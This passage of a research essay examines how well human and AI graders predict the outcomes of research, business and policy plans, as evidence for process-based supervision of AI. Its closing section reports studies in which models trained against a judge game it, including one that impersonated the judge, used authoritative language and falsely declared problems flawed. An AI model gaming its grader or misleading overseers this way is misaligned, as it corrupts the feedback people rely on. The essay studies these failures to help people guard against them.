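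| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The correlation of 0.09 in the top fifth of NIH applications therefore suggests a correlation of about 0.2 across all applications. This figure is rough because citations are far from normally distributed, with a few grants earning an enormous number. Another common correction gives 0.41, which can't be right. It assumes that citations keep falling at the same rate as percentiles get worse, so the average grant would have none by about the 45th percentile.

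Results from other funders vary. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) describes a moderate correlation between review scores and citations at a biological-sciences funder. There, too, outcomes were known only for the 227 projects funded out of 2,063 applications. The same paper cites a review of 105 studies, which concluded that grant review is at best a weak predictor of later performance. The review's clearest finding was a bias against innovative work. If graders of AI research share that bias, process-based supervision will train the AI to avoid unusual projects, including those that would have succeeded.

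### Reviewers disagree most about good proposals

A judgment can't predict much if it depends on who makes it. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH's review process with 25 real applications and found that the result of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. Each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score (Hamilton, 2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*).

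Discussion made grant review panels look more reliable than they were. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement of 0.08 between individual reviewers, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Members had persuaded each other without getting any closer to what another panel would have decided. A developer who lets graders confer before marking an AI's plan could mistake their consensus for evidence that they are right.

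The NIH had eventually funded all 25 of the applications that Pier and colleagues used, so range restriction applies here as well. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, studied 2,076 NIH applications of every quality. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept less than the top 69% of applications, their estimate of reliability fell to exactly zero. Part of that drop is mechanical, because they chose the top applications by the same scores whose reliability they were measuring. Still, reviewers evidently agree far more about which proposals are weak than about which are excellent.

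Reliability limits how well a judgment can predict anything. If reviewers' errors are random, the correlation between their scores and an outcome can't exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. One NIH reviewer's scores have a reliability of 0.34, so the limit is 0.58. For the average of three reviewers, it is 0.78. The actual correlations are much lower than either limit, so random error can't be the only problem.

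Choosing graders for their expertise may not make their judgments more reliable. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the topic disagreed slightly more than general panel members did, though the researchers had expected them to agree more. The reliability of a single reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and a funder would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation depended on the particular application or had no identifiable cause, so replacing a few graders who often disagree with the others would do little to reduce it.

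AI graders could supply many reviews cheaply, but the first evidence on grants shows only modest agreement with experts. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) tested medium-sized open models on applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the experts' scores, about 56% of the correlation between two experts' scores. The model was given only titles and summaries, and larger models may do better, although on the TASTE benchmark of AI safety proposals even the best model matched experts' choices less often than people did. Agreement with experts also doesn't ensure that a model predicts outcomes well. If experts' scores have a correlation of 0.2 with outcomes, and a model's scores add no useful information to them, the model's correlation with outcomes would be only about 0.33 × 0.2, or 0.07.

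### Conference papers and their citations

Reviewers of finished papers have more information, because they can see the results. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested its reviewers' consistency by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees.

In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 882 papers from the 2021 conference. The committees disagreed about 23% of them, where random decisions would have produced 35% disagreement, and a different committee would again have changed about half of the accepted papers. They disagreed most about which papers to choose for special presentations. One set of committees chose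 29 and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) counted citations to the 2014 papers seven years later. They used the logarithm of the count so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between quality scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers and found a correlation of 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

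Range restriction explains some of the difference in correlation between accepted and rejected papers. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of submissions, so scores varied much more among the rejected papers. If everything were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.22 in the lower three-quarters would imply about 0.3 across all submissions and about 0.15 among the accepted papers. The observed correlation among accepted papers was 0.05, but its 95% interval just reaches 0.15. The reviewers may have been worse at ranking good papers than at ranking poor ones, or the sample may have been too small to measure how well they ranked the good ones.

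How well graders predict outcomes also seems to depend on the question they answer. NeurIPS reviewers separately judged whether a paper might have a major impact, and those judgments had a correlation of 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers. The reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation, 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers then find easier to cite. A developer who wants to reward useful research should therefore probably ask graders how useful a step will be, not how good it is. But clear writing may sway their answers, and an AI could learn to write clearly without doing better research.

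Citations are a poor measure of research quality. A flawed paper may be cited often because people dispute it, and few people may cite a rigorous one if they aren't interested in the question it settles. The correlation between reviewers' scores and citations may therefore be weak partly because reviewers value qualities that citations don't measure. If a competitor trained an AI on citations, the AI would learn whatever attracts them, whether or not that makes the research better.

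Authors may know things about their work that reviewers miss. In 2023, 1,342 researchers who had submitted several papers to ICML, another large machine-learning conference, ranked their own submissions. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that these rankings predicted citations over the next 16 months better than the review scores did. Ranking papers also gives an author less room to exaggerate than rating each one would. A grader could likewise ask an AI to rank its own proposals, although its answers would become less trustworthy if training rewarded it for getting the proposal it prefers approved. Even honest authors are unsure how their papers compare. Co-authors who had submitted several papers together to NeurIPS in 2021 disagreed on which was better about a third of the time.

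### Forecasting which findings will replicate

Researchers are much better at predicting whether a published result will hold up when someone repeats the study. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four projects that had asked researchers to forecast whether 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. The researchers answered surveys and traded in prediction markets, where a contract paid out if a finding replicated, so its price estimated the probability that it would.

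Roughly half of the findings failed to replicate, and the markets were right about 73% of all the findings. Market prices correlated with the results at 0.58, and average survey answers at 0.56. Both correlations are about as high as the average validity in Karelaia and Hogarth's mostly laboratory tasks, and far higher than any found in grant review.

Several things probably helped the forecasters. They could read the original paper, including its sample size and the strength of its statistical evidence, and findings with stronger evidence did replicate more often. They were also predicting a specific event that would follow within months or a few years and didn't depend on whether the topic became fashionable or a rival published first. Finally, the forecasts were averaged over many people, which reduced noise.

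These forecasts show that people can judge research well when the evidence has already been reported. Because a trivial finding can also replicate, the forecasts don't show that the same people could have said in advance which studies were worth doing.

### What this means for grading an AI's research

Suppose an AI is looking for a drug that slows a disease. When it proposes the whole project, its grader has no results to look at, like a grant reviewer or the first reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues. The evidence suggests that the grader can weed out poor proposals but can't reliably rank good ones.

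Her task becomes easier later in the project. If the AI has run a pilot experiment and proposes a follow-up, she can see the pilot's data before judging the new step. Process-based supervision allows this because it only forbids rewarding a step based on what happens after it. Her question also becomes narrower. Predicting whether a second experiment will settle an ambiguous result is more like forecasting a replication than predicting citations seven years away. None of these studies measured how well experts judge the next step of a project already under way, although that would be most of a grader's work.

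In some fields, graders could judge finished work instead. If an AI does computational research in a sealed data centre, the developer can treat an entire short project as one step and have graders mark the results, as they would a mathematical solution. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study noticed many more weaknesses once they could see results and code. But a longer step gives the AI more opportunity to hide a flaw or select only the flattering results. The approach doesn't work for a drug trial, where the AI's actions affect the outside world long before there is finished work to judge.

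Judging long-term impact is the hardest of these tasks, and graders can't avoid it entirely. Somebody has to decide which questions the AI should work on, and sensible steps towards an unimportant result are still wasted effort. A developer could let people choose the questions and use the AI for the steps. This would limit the damage from poor forecasts but would also give up any advantage the AI might have in choosing what to study.

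Training may make the grader's job harder. At first, an AI's plans vary widely in quality, and the grader can teach it a lot by rejecting the bad ones. As the AI improves, more of its plans resemble the applications that funders accept, and among those, reviewers' scores predict little about outcomes. If a grader's judgments have a correlation of 0.3 with outcomes across all plans, she would pick the better of two about 60% of the time. Among the tenth of plans she scores highest, the correlation would drop to about 0.13, and she would pick the better one 54% of the time. Process-based supervision may therefore work well for training a competent AI researcher but take much longer to produce an outstanding one.

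## Do judgments of business plans and policies predict their outcomes?

Someone grading an AI's business strategy has to predict what customers and competitors will do, and someone grading a policy proposal has to predict how officials and the public will respond. Several research teams have tested predictions like these by comparing the scores judges gave to plans with what happened later.

### A business plan competition in Nigeria

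The YouWiN! competition, open to Nigerians aged 40 or younger, gave winners grants averaging almost $50,000. McKenzie and Sansone's *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* compares the judges' scores from the competition's first round, in 2011, with how the businesses were doing three years later.

The competition attracted 23,844 applications. After a basic screening, the organisers offered 6,000 applicants a short training course, and then received 4,517 plans, which averaged 13,000 words plus financial projections. Twenty judges with business expertise and local knowledge marked the plans on ten criteria without knowing who had written them, typically spending 30 to 45 minutes on each. They were asked to identify the firms most likely to succeed, rather than those that would gain most from a grant.

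Their scores barely predicted how the firms did. Among the firms that didn't win, those with higher scores did slightly worse on survival, employment, sales and profits, though these differences could all be due to chance. Among the winners, scores predicted only employment, with a correlation of at most about 0.15. Part of that correlation may be due to the grants, which were larger for winners with higher scores.

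The sample was large enough to reveal a weak relationship, since each group contained more than 1,050 firms, which gives a margin of error of about 0.06 on a correlation. Range restriction, the narrowing of the spread of scores by selection, is a more plausible reason the judges' scores didn't predict success, but it probably can't fully explain the result. If scores had correlated at 0.3 with success across all 4,517 plans, a correlation of about 0.1 should have remained among the semi-finalists who didn't win, assuming normal distributions. The initial screening had also removed three-quarters of the applicants, and the judges might have predicted success better if they had seen the weakest ones.

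The judges' marks on specific questions predicted outcomes somewhat better than their general impressions did, as was also true at NeurIPS. Among firms that didn't win, the mark for the owner's ability to manage predicted all four outcomes, mostly because it helped predict whether the owner would be running a business at all. Among winners, the mark for job creation predicted how many people the firm employed. The mark for overall promise, which was meant to capture anything the other criteria had missed, predicted none of the outcomes.

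The competition also shows how much a committee's approval can help a plan to succeed. After three years, 93.6% of the winners were running a business, compared with 58.4% of the others. The organisers chose 720 of the winners at random from the semi-finalists, so McKenzie could show in earlier work that the grants themselves improved survival and growth.

McKenzie and Sansone tested whether a formula trained on outcomes would have done better. They tried simple statistical models that used facts about the owners, such as age, gender and scores on a reasoning test. For firms that didn't win, these models explained 8% to 12% of the variation in profits, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.3. Machine-learning methods with 566 possible predictors did about as well. Even the best models typically identified only a fifth of the firms that ended up in the top tenth, while picking at random would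 have identified a tenth.

Models trained on three years of results from about a thousand firms predicted outcomes better than the judges did, but their predictions would be of little use to an AI adviser. The models predicted that men in their thirties with high test scores would do better. An investor could use that prediction (though it might be illegal or unfair), but an adviser can't change those traits in a founder. The researchers had no access to the text of the plans, so they couldn't test whether outcome data would also show which strategies work.

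In a smaller competition in Ghana, Fafchamps and Woodruff found that judges' evaluations did have some predictive power, even after allowing for survey data about the owners. The firms there had been operating for nine years on average, so the judges had a track record to consider, whereas most of the Nigerian applicants wanted to start a new firm.

### Start-ups at MIT

Experienced entrepreneurs predicted outcomes better than the Nigerian judges in a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), despite having much less to read. MIT's Venture Mentoring Service gives free advice to students, staff and alumni with business ideas. A staff member sends a short summary of each idea to all the active mentors, who reply if they would like to work on it. In *Are "Better" Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015) used the share of mentors who volunteered as a measure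 of how good the idea looked.

The researchers studied 652 ventures that joined between 2005 and 2012. By the summer of 2014, 22.4% had reached the market and were earning regular revenue. Ventures that attracted one standard deviation more interest were 5.4 percentage points more likely to have done so, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13. The difference was 3.8 points after the researchers controlled for features such as industry and whether the venture had filed for a patent or similar protection.

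The mentors' interest probably didn't cause the ventures' success. Founders never learned how many mentors had volunteered, and each venture started with two to four mentors regardless of that number. Interest also predicted success among ventures that had barely met their mentors. The study therefore separates predicting success from causing it better than most research on investors, whose approval brings money and publicity. But the service asked mentors whether they wanted to help with an idea, not whether it would succeed. People asked directly for a forecast might predict better.

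The mentors' interest predicted success for ventures in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, especially those based on academic research or with intellectual property to protect. It predicted little or nothing for ventures in consumer products, websites and business software. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, the version published in 2020, covers 537 ventures and 251 experts and reports the same difference between industries.

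Scott and colleagues suggest that a venture built around an invention tends to stick to its original idea, so mentors are judging roughly what the company will later sell. Software founders can experiment cheaply and often end up with a completely different product. If that explanation is right, part of the problem for software is that mentors judge the plan only once. A grader using process-based supervision would judge each change of direction as the AI proposed it. That might be easier than predicting the whole path from a one-page summary, but the study doesn't test it.

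Industry experience didn't seem to matter much. In the science-based industries, interest from mentors who had mainly worked in other sectors predicted success, while interest from specialists did not. This doesn't mean that specialists are worse judges, because a venture had on average about 30 potential evaluators from its own industry and 110 from others, and the combined opinion of a larger group is less noisy.

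The mentors did more than reject hopeless ideas. Ventures in the lowest three-fifths for mentor interest had similar chances of success, and the chances rose markedly in the top two-fifths. Grant review panels usually show the opposite pattern, finding it easier to spot weak proposals than to rank strong ones. Among ventures that professional investors had funded, though, mentor interest no longer predicted which would reach the market. Fewer than a fifth of the ventures had such funding, so range restriction, a small sample or both could explain this.

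The mentors replied independently by email or on paper, whereas judges who decide together may correct some of each other's mistakes. Hacamo (2025), in *Discussion of "Group Decision Making Under Real World Uncertainty"*, summarises a study by Tristan Fitzgerald and Korok Ray of an investment programme for young companies. Judges working alone gave higher scores to start-ups whose founders shared their gender, ethnicity or school. This bias largely disappeared in groups, and groups that had to reach consensus were better on average at detecting good start-ups. On NIH panels, by contrast, discussion made members agree more with each other but no more with other panels. Discussion may therefore remove a personal bias while adding an error that the whole group shares.

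### Inventions and a longer review

Reviews at the Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, took far longer, at five to seven hours each. Inventors paid a fee, about $185 in 1995, to find out whether their idea had commercial potential. An analyst, usually an engineer, studied the inventor's documents, searched databases and compared the idea with similar ones in a library of past reviews. The analyst then rated it on 37 characteristics and proposed an overall grade, from A (recommended for development) to E (strongly advised to stop), for colleagues to discuss at a meeting.

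*Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) reports outcomes for 559 inventions reviewed between 1989 and 1993. It counts an invention as a success if the inventor ever sold it, which took about a year and a half on average. Sixty (11%) succeeded.

| Grade | Inventions | Share that reached the market |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 71% |
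| B | 38 | 24% |
| C | 82 | 20% |
| D | 341 | 4% |
| E | 70 | 1% |

If grades A to C count as predictions of success, the analysts correctly predicted 45 of the 60 successes and 396 of the 499 failures. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.38. Among the inventions that reached the market, those with better grades tended to earn better returns. The median return was a gain of 26% for grades A and B and a loss of 28.5% for grade D.

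In a second sample, of 465 inventions reviewed between 1994 and 2001, the analysts had become more cautious and gave 83% of the inventions a D. Åstebro and Koehler report that 81.1% of the predictions were correct, slightly more than before. But their figures for each grade imply that the analysts now identified only about 14 of 40 successes, and that the correlation fell to about 0.15.

The percentage of correct predictions can be misleading because most inventions fail. Someone who predicted failure every time would have been right about 89% of the time in the first sample and 91% in the second, but those predictions would have helped nobody. *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics* (Astebro and Elhedhli, 2006) presents a simple model of how these experts made decisions, which counts an invention's good and bad features separately. The model predicted 86.0% of outcomes correctly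 in later cases, but the same caution applies to that figure. The model is more useful for showing how simple the experts' method was. A developer could easily teach such a method to an AI grader.

The analysts' judgments may also have been partly self-fulfilling. They advised nearly three-quarters of the inventors in the first sample to stop, and some presumably dropped ideas that might have sold. But inventors in the later period received advice too, and the correlation was much lower.

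The task in the first sample was easier than the Nigerian one in several ways, so the five to seven hours of work may not fully explain the good results. Anyone could pay for a review, so the analysts saw many hopeless ideas, and success required only some sales within a fairly short time. The decline in the second sample shows that a long, structured review doesn't guarantee high validity.

### Forecasting politics

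Policy judgments are harder to test because countries rarely try two policies on comparable populations and wait to see which works. Researchers have instead studied the simpler tasks of forecasting political events and the results of experiments.

The best-known study of political forecasts is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over roughly two decades, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with those of well-informed amateurs, random guesses and simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. Expertise barely helped, as Kahneman and Klein noted, and the simple rules often did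 better than the experts.

Experts' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on their credentials. Those who drew on many ideas and admitted exceptions were more accurate than those who explained most events with a single big theory. Experts with one theory did worst on long-term questions within their own speciality. A grader who chooses plans because they fit a compelling theory could be making the same mistake, and an AI trained on those choices would learn to supply such theories.

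The experts in this study predicted what would happen in the world, whereas a grader needs to predict the difference a policy would make, so the study doesn't directly measure how well anyone can grade a policy. An economist may have no idea whether unemployment will rise next year and still be right that a certain subsidy would lower it. The results of experiments are closer to what a grader needs to predict, because experiments compare people who received a treatment with similar people who didn't.

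### Forecasting experiments

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academics to forecast the results of a simple experiment on motivation. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. The researchers divided them into 18 groups and encouraged each group differently. Some earned a bonus for every 100 points, for example, while others received only a psychological incentive, such as a comparison with their peers. The academics first saw the results for three of the groups, which showed roughly how strongly people respond to money. They then predicted the average score in each of the other 15.

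The average forecast of the 208 academics who finished had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, though with only 15 groups, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.9. The average forecast had smaller errors than 96% of the individual academics. It also ranked the 15 groups more accurately, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, compared with about 0.4 for the typical individual.

According to the formula for averaging judges, a large crowd can double an individual's validity only if any two people's forecasts correlate at about 0.25, so the academics must have been making largely different mistakes. A panel of five would already reach a validity of about 0.63. Averaging copies of one AI grader would help much less, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

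Expertise didn't help with the ranking. Professors with more citations were no more accurate, and neither were those who had studied the particular kind of incentive. Undergraduates, business students and online workers ranked the groups as well as the academics did. The online workers' average ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual ranking. The academics were better only at estimating how high the scores would be.

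By contrast, impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would work best in a much larger trial of ways to persuade people to exercise. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 54 programmes on 61,000 members of a gym chain. While the programmes lasted, 45% of them significantly increased weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%. The most effective offered a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout.

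Forecasters may have failed here because the programmes were too similar. Scientists had designed all 54 to increase exercise, much as all the proposals in a final funding round come from capable researchers. In the key-pressing experiment, by contrast, the groups ranged from people who received no bonus to people who were paid well for each point, so it was easy to guess which would try harder. The gym results were also noisy, so part of the final ranking was due to chance and could not have been predicted. Each programme had only about 1,100 participants on average, and *Social experiments and the often-neglected role of theory* (2023) points out that even a study this large may fail to detect individual effects.

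### Ranking options and estimating effects

Forecasters often know which option is better but not how much good it will do. Research on nudges shows how large errors about the size of an effect can be. A nudge is a small change meant to influence behaviour without forbidding anything or changing costs much, such as rewording a reminder letter. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers 126 randomised trials with 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest US "nudge units", which test such ideas for governments. The average nudge increased the desired behaviour by 8.7 percentage points in published academic studies, but by only 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that journals' tendency to publish striking results explains about 70% of the gap.

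Most forecasters overestimated the nudge units' effects, but nudge practitioners made almost perfectly calibrated forecasts, presumably because they see the disappointing trials as well as the successful ones. A person or an AI that learned about nudges mainly from journals would expect effects about six times too large.

Optimism of this sort can make experts' forecasts less accurate than a prediction of no effect. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared experts' forecasts with those of a "null model", which predicts that every treatment will have no effect. The forecasts covered the gym programmes, text messages that encouraged vaccination, and the nudge units' trials. Simple models such as this one did at least as well as the experts.

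But a null model, which predicts zero effect for every letter, can't help a government choose which one to send. Suppose three letters would raise tax payments by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and an expert forecasts 6, 8 and 10. Her average error is 6 points, compared with 2 for the null model, but she ranks the letters correctly.

When training an AI, which kind of error matters more depends on the choice the AI faces. If it is choosing between letters, a grader who exaggerates every effect by the same factor still rewards the best letter most. The exaggeration does harm when the AI is choosing between sending a letter and doing nothing. Suppose sending any letter costs as much as a 3-point increase is worth. A grader who expects a letter to produce an 8.7-point increase will teach the AI to send it, for an apparent net gain of 5.7 points. If the true effect is 1.4 points, the government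 loses the equivalent of 1.6 points each time. Exaggeration also distorts choices between kinds of policy if graders are more optimistic about one kind than another. For instance, they might know the true effect of a tax cut but still believe the published claims about letters.

### More recent forecasts, by people and by AI

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed the first 100 projects on a website where social scientists invite predictions of their experiments' results before publishing them. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters again overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was quite predictive of the real effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the particular field made no difference.

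People who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate. But people who forecast one study accurately tended to do well on others, so past results could identify a group of unusually good forecasters. The Social Science Prediction Platform recommends averaging even a small number of forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and shrinking predictions towards realistic values. Shrinking predictions requires some outcome data. A few dozen completed studies may be enough to learn that forecasts are generally too high, though learning which policies work may require far more.

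Language models can forecast experiments too. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, simulate the survey answers of many different Americans, with and without each experimental treatment. Across 70 survey experiments, the simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and the model did just as well on studies that were still unpublished when its training data ended. It was less accurate for large trials that measured real behaviour, such as visits to a gym. Models have improved much since then, so these figures are best treated as a minimum for current models.

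A similar test for corporate strategy would be much harder to run. If a model judges an old plan, its training data may include how the company fared, which would make its foresight look better than it is. With a new plan, the model will be obsolete by the time anyone knows the result. Developers could train models only on text from before a certain date and test them on later events, but it would still take five years to find out how well today's best models predict the outcomes of five-year strategies.

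### The studies side by side

Some of these studies measured outcomes as yes or no, which lowers the ordinary correlation, especially when successes are rare. The table below converts their correlations to the same scale as the others, on the assumption that each venture has an underlying degree of success and reaches the market if this passes a threshold. This raises the correlation for the MIT mentors from 0.13 to about 0.18. For the Canadian analysts, it rises from 0.38 to about 0.68 in the first sample and from 0.15 to about 0.34 in the second. These conversions are approximate and assume normal distributions. The last column gives the chance that the judges would pick the better of two randomly chosen cases.

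| Who judged what | Time until outcome | Correlation | Better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian judges: business plans that didn't win (McKenzie and Sansone) | 3 years | about 0 | about 50% |
| Nigerian judges: employment at winning firms (McKenzie and Sansone) | 3 years | at most 0.15 | at most 55% |
| MIT mentors: summaries of start-up ideas (Scott and colleagues) | about 2–9 years | 0.18 | 56% |
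| Canadian analysts: inventions, 1989–1993 (Åstebro and Koehler) | about 1.5 years | 0.68 | 74% |
| Canadian analysts: inventions, 1994–2001 (Åstebro and Koehler) | about 1.5 years | 0.34 | 61% |
| Political experts: world events (Tetlock) | up to about 10 years | no single figure | little above chance |
| One academic: ways to motivate workers (DellaVigna and Pope) | already run | 0.4 | 63% |
| Average of 208 academics: the same treatments (DellaVigna and Pope) | already run | 0.77 | 78% |
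| Impartial judges: gym programmes (Milkman and colleagues) | about 4 weeks | none found | about 50% |

The table leaves out the nudge trials, where the main finding was about the size of effects.

Judgments were least predictive in most of the studies with long delays, but the delay may not be the cause. The gym judges failed to predict results that arrived within weeks. The MIT mentors predicted outcomes for medical devices but not for software over the same period. Judges seem to do best when the options differ widely in quality and when success depends on something they can examine now, such as whether an invention works. Many corporate strategies meet neither condition. An AI's plans won't either, because they will all look competent after some training and their success will depend on how other people react.

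A correlation of 0.18 would give an AI some useful guidance, but the Nigerian result would give it almost none. A developer who trained an AI strategist on ratings like those could spend a lot on graders and get an AI that writes better business plans but is no better at running a business.

But most of these studies tested quick ratings. Scott and colleagues' mentors read a short summary, and DellaVigna and Pope's academics took a few minutes. Even the Canadian analysts spent less than a day on each invention. None tested the much longer audits that MONA allows.

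More time would help graders only if they used it to learn something new. The Nigerian plans were already long and detailed, and models with hundreds of facts about the applicants still predicted poorly, so reading the same plan for a week would probably not improve predictions. Calling potential customers, checking a supplier's prices or looking up what happened to similar firms might improve them, because that information wasn't in the plan.

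## Do judgments hold up when an AI is trained to satisfy the grader?

Grant applicants and founders also want high marks, but each makes only a few attempts and learns little from a rejection. An AI in training may write thousands of proposals and get a mark for every one. Training reinforces whatever the grader likes, including what she likes by mistake. How well she predicts the outcomes of ordinary human work can therefore overstate how well she would guide an AI that is learning to please her. MONA doesn't solve this problem, because it targets multi-step reward hacking, and a bad proposal that earns approval by itself is a single-step hack.

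### How much of a winning score is error?

Suppose a grader's score for a plan is the plan's true quality plus an error:

S = Q + E.

Suppose also that quality and error are independent, normally distributed with an average of zero, and measured in standard deviations of quality. If scores correlate with quality at r, then on average r² of a plan's score is quality and the rest is error. Most judges of research and business plans did worse than r = 0.5, and even at that level, three-quarters of a high score is error on average.

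If the AI drafts n plans and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, that plan has an expected quality of r·m_n and an expected error of m_n·(1 − r²)/r. Here m_n is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.56 for two draws and 2.51 for 100. The table uses r = 0.5. In its last column, one plan in 1,000 is average except for a trick that adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its quality.

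| Plans drafted | Winner's score | Quality | Error | Quality if the trick exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.77 | 2.31 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 1.25 | 3.76 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 6.48 | 1.62 | 4.86 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 7.70 | 1.93 | 5.78 | 0.75 |

Without the trick, error makes up three-quarters of the winning plan's score, however many plans the AI writes, so the score greatly overstates how good the plan is. But writing more plans still leads to a better winner, which is half as far above average as the plan a perfect grader would choose.

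With the trick available, searching through more plans eventually leads to a worse choice. A set of ten plans rarely includes the trick, so it has little effect. A set of a thousand usually does, and its top-scoring plan is slightly worse on average than the top-scoring plan from a set of ten. A validity study would probably miss the problem, because the trick lowers the correlation between scores and quality only from 0.50 to 0.49, and 82% of samples of 200 plans wouldn't contain it.

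Errors can do the same damage without any trick if they have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. A plan of ordinary quality would then get an error of 20 or more about once in 8,000 plans. A plan could also score 20 with a quality of 5 and an error of 15, but only about one plan in 3.5 million has a quality of 5 or more. So nearly all the plans that score 20 are of ordinary quality, and as n grows, the winner's expected quality falls back towards the average. A study of a few hundred cases can't show how heavy the tails of a grader's errors are.

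Unlike picking from a fixed pool, reinforcement learning makes the features of high-scoring outputs more common in each new batch. A high-scoring trick can go from appearing in one plan in 1,000 to appearing in nearly all of them.

### What happens to AI judges during training

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described this kind of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Training against a reward model first improved true quality and then reduced it, though the decline was smaller with larger reward models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, described a similar problem with human graders. Training on human approval could make a model's answers more convincing without making them more correct.

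More capable models still exploit their judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and judged whether the final answer was right, and its judgments were used as the reward. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

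Training on these verdicts improved the model at first. Its judge solved about 67% of the problems, and the model went from slightly below that to 72.6%. Then the model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. It had learned to write comments impersonating the judge, use authoritative language and declare problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge about 90% of the time. The judge's assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

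Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so training with the weak judge had achieved more than half of the possible improvement before performance fell. To keep that improvement, a developer has to stop training near the peak, but they can't tell where the peak is without correct answers. A developer training a strategy adviser wouldn't have those answers.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Haosen Wang, 2026) used much smaller models, but its results allow a judge's validity before training to be compared directly with its behaviour later. The models learned to solve grade-school word problems, and the judges said yes or no to each solution without seeing the correct answer. The table shows results for a 0.5-billion-parameter model under five judges. The second column gives the chance that a judge would score a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

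| Judge and its size in billions of parameters | Prefers right to wrong, before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 | 89% | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 | 84% | 27% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 | 84% | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 7 | 83% | 27% | 89% |
| OLMo 2, 1 | 76% | 43% | 99% |

Four of these judges started out better at choosing between two options than any of the judges of business plans and policies, though their task was easier. All but the best of these four went on to accept at least three-quarters of wrong answers. The three that started at 83% or 84% also ended up noticeably different from one another, so a validity figure from before training is only a rough guide to how well a judge will hold up.

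Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than about 4 percentage points. The judges were not the only cause, because the 0.5-billion-parameter model made no clear progress even when Wang rewarded it for correct answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 5.4 points when rewarded for correct answers, but made no detectable gain when rewarded by the judges. Models exploited judges less deeply when the judges were more accurate at the start (rank correlation −0.69), though with only 12 pairings the 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14.

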